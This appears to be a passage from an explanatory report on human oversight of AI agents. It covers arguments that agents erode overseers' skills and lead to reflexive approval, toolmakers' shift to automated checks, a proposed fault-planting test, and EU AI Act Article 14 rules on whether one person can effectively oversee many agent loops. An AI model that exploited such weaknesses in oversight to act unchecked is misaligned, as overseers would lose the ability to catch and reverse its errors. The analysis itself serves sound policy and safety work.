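Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make their overseers worse at overseeing them. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases where the machine needs help. They want developers to design agents around how overseers think, partly by requiring more effort from overseers at well-chosen points. For example, a reviewer might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.

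The evidence that people lose skills is weaker for agents than for some other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own reports and on studies of chatbots, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

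Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards automated checks and fewer interruptions. This loses little oversight where people already approve requests by reflex. Making each request take more effort to approve would probably make people approve even more reflexively.

Like the toolmakers, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens to the attention that automation frees. The toolmakers hope people will spend it on the actions that matter most, while Mitchell and colleagues expect people to gradually stop overseeing the agents and lose the skills to resume.

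A team could test this by planting faults only in high-stakes requests, then comparing reviewers who also handle routine requests with those who don't. If the second group catches more faults, and still does after six months, fewer interruptions are better. A decline over those months would support Mitchell and colleagues. Until then, it seems sensible to remove routine requests and ask reviewers for extra effort only on the few that could do lasting harm. People may resist even that, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

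Passi co-wrote the position paper, the developer study and the laboratory report, so the three papers' broad agreement that users carry too much of the burden isn't independent confirmation.

### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, effective human oversight will soon be a legal requirement for some AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of this part of the AI Act. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

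- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

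Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These are AI systems used in products that EU safety law already regulates, for example as safety components, and systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not automatically high-risk. The maintenance agent probably isn't high-risk because it looks after a company's software, but a similar agent that sorted job applications probably would be.

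No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

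The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard yet for what counts as effective oversight.

### Whether one overseer of many loops could comply

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit how many decision loops one person may oversee. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

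Whether oversight meets the legal standard sometimes depends on how strictly courts and regulators read the word "effectively". Suppose one person oversees an agent with seven loops that a company uses to sort job applications. On a lenient reading, the provider complies if it supplies clear instructions, a dashboard, a way to reverse each rejection and a stop button, because the law requires only that people be *able* to oversee the system. On a stricter reading, the person must also have a realistic chance of noticing a wrongful rejection. The stricter reading fits better with the law's stated aim of preventing or minimising risks. If a test with planted applications showed that the overseer caught one wrongful rejection in five, it would be hard to call the oversight effective.

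*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that the requirements suit agents at all. The requirements assume that people can follow what an agent does in real time, and that someone can halt it or reverse its actions. With seven loops, a stop button might leave the system in an unsafe state, where half the applicants have rejection letters and the rest have received nothing.

The deployer also usually chooses how many loops each person oversees, and the Act imposes lighter duties on deployers than on providers. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this doesn't clearly require them to implement complex oversight measures. A deployer could therefore appoint a well-trained person and still give that person more loops than anyone could follow.

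One overseer could probably comply if the hiring agent held each proposed rejection until they had reviewed it, and the rejections came slowly enough to review properly. An overseer who sees only a stream of completed rejections probably could not, even with the power to reverse them, because they couldn't tell which ones to reverse.
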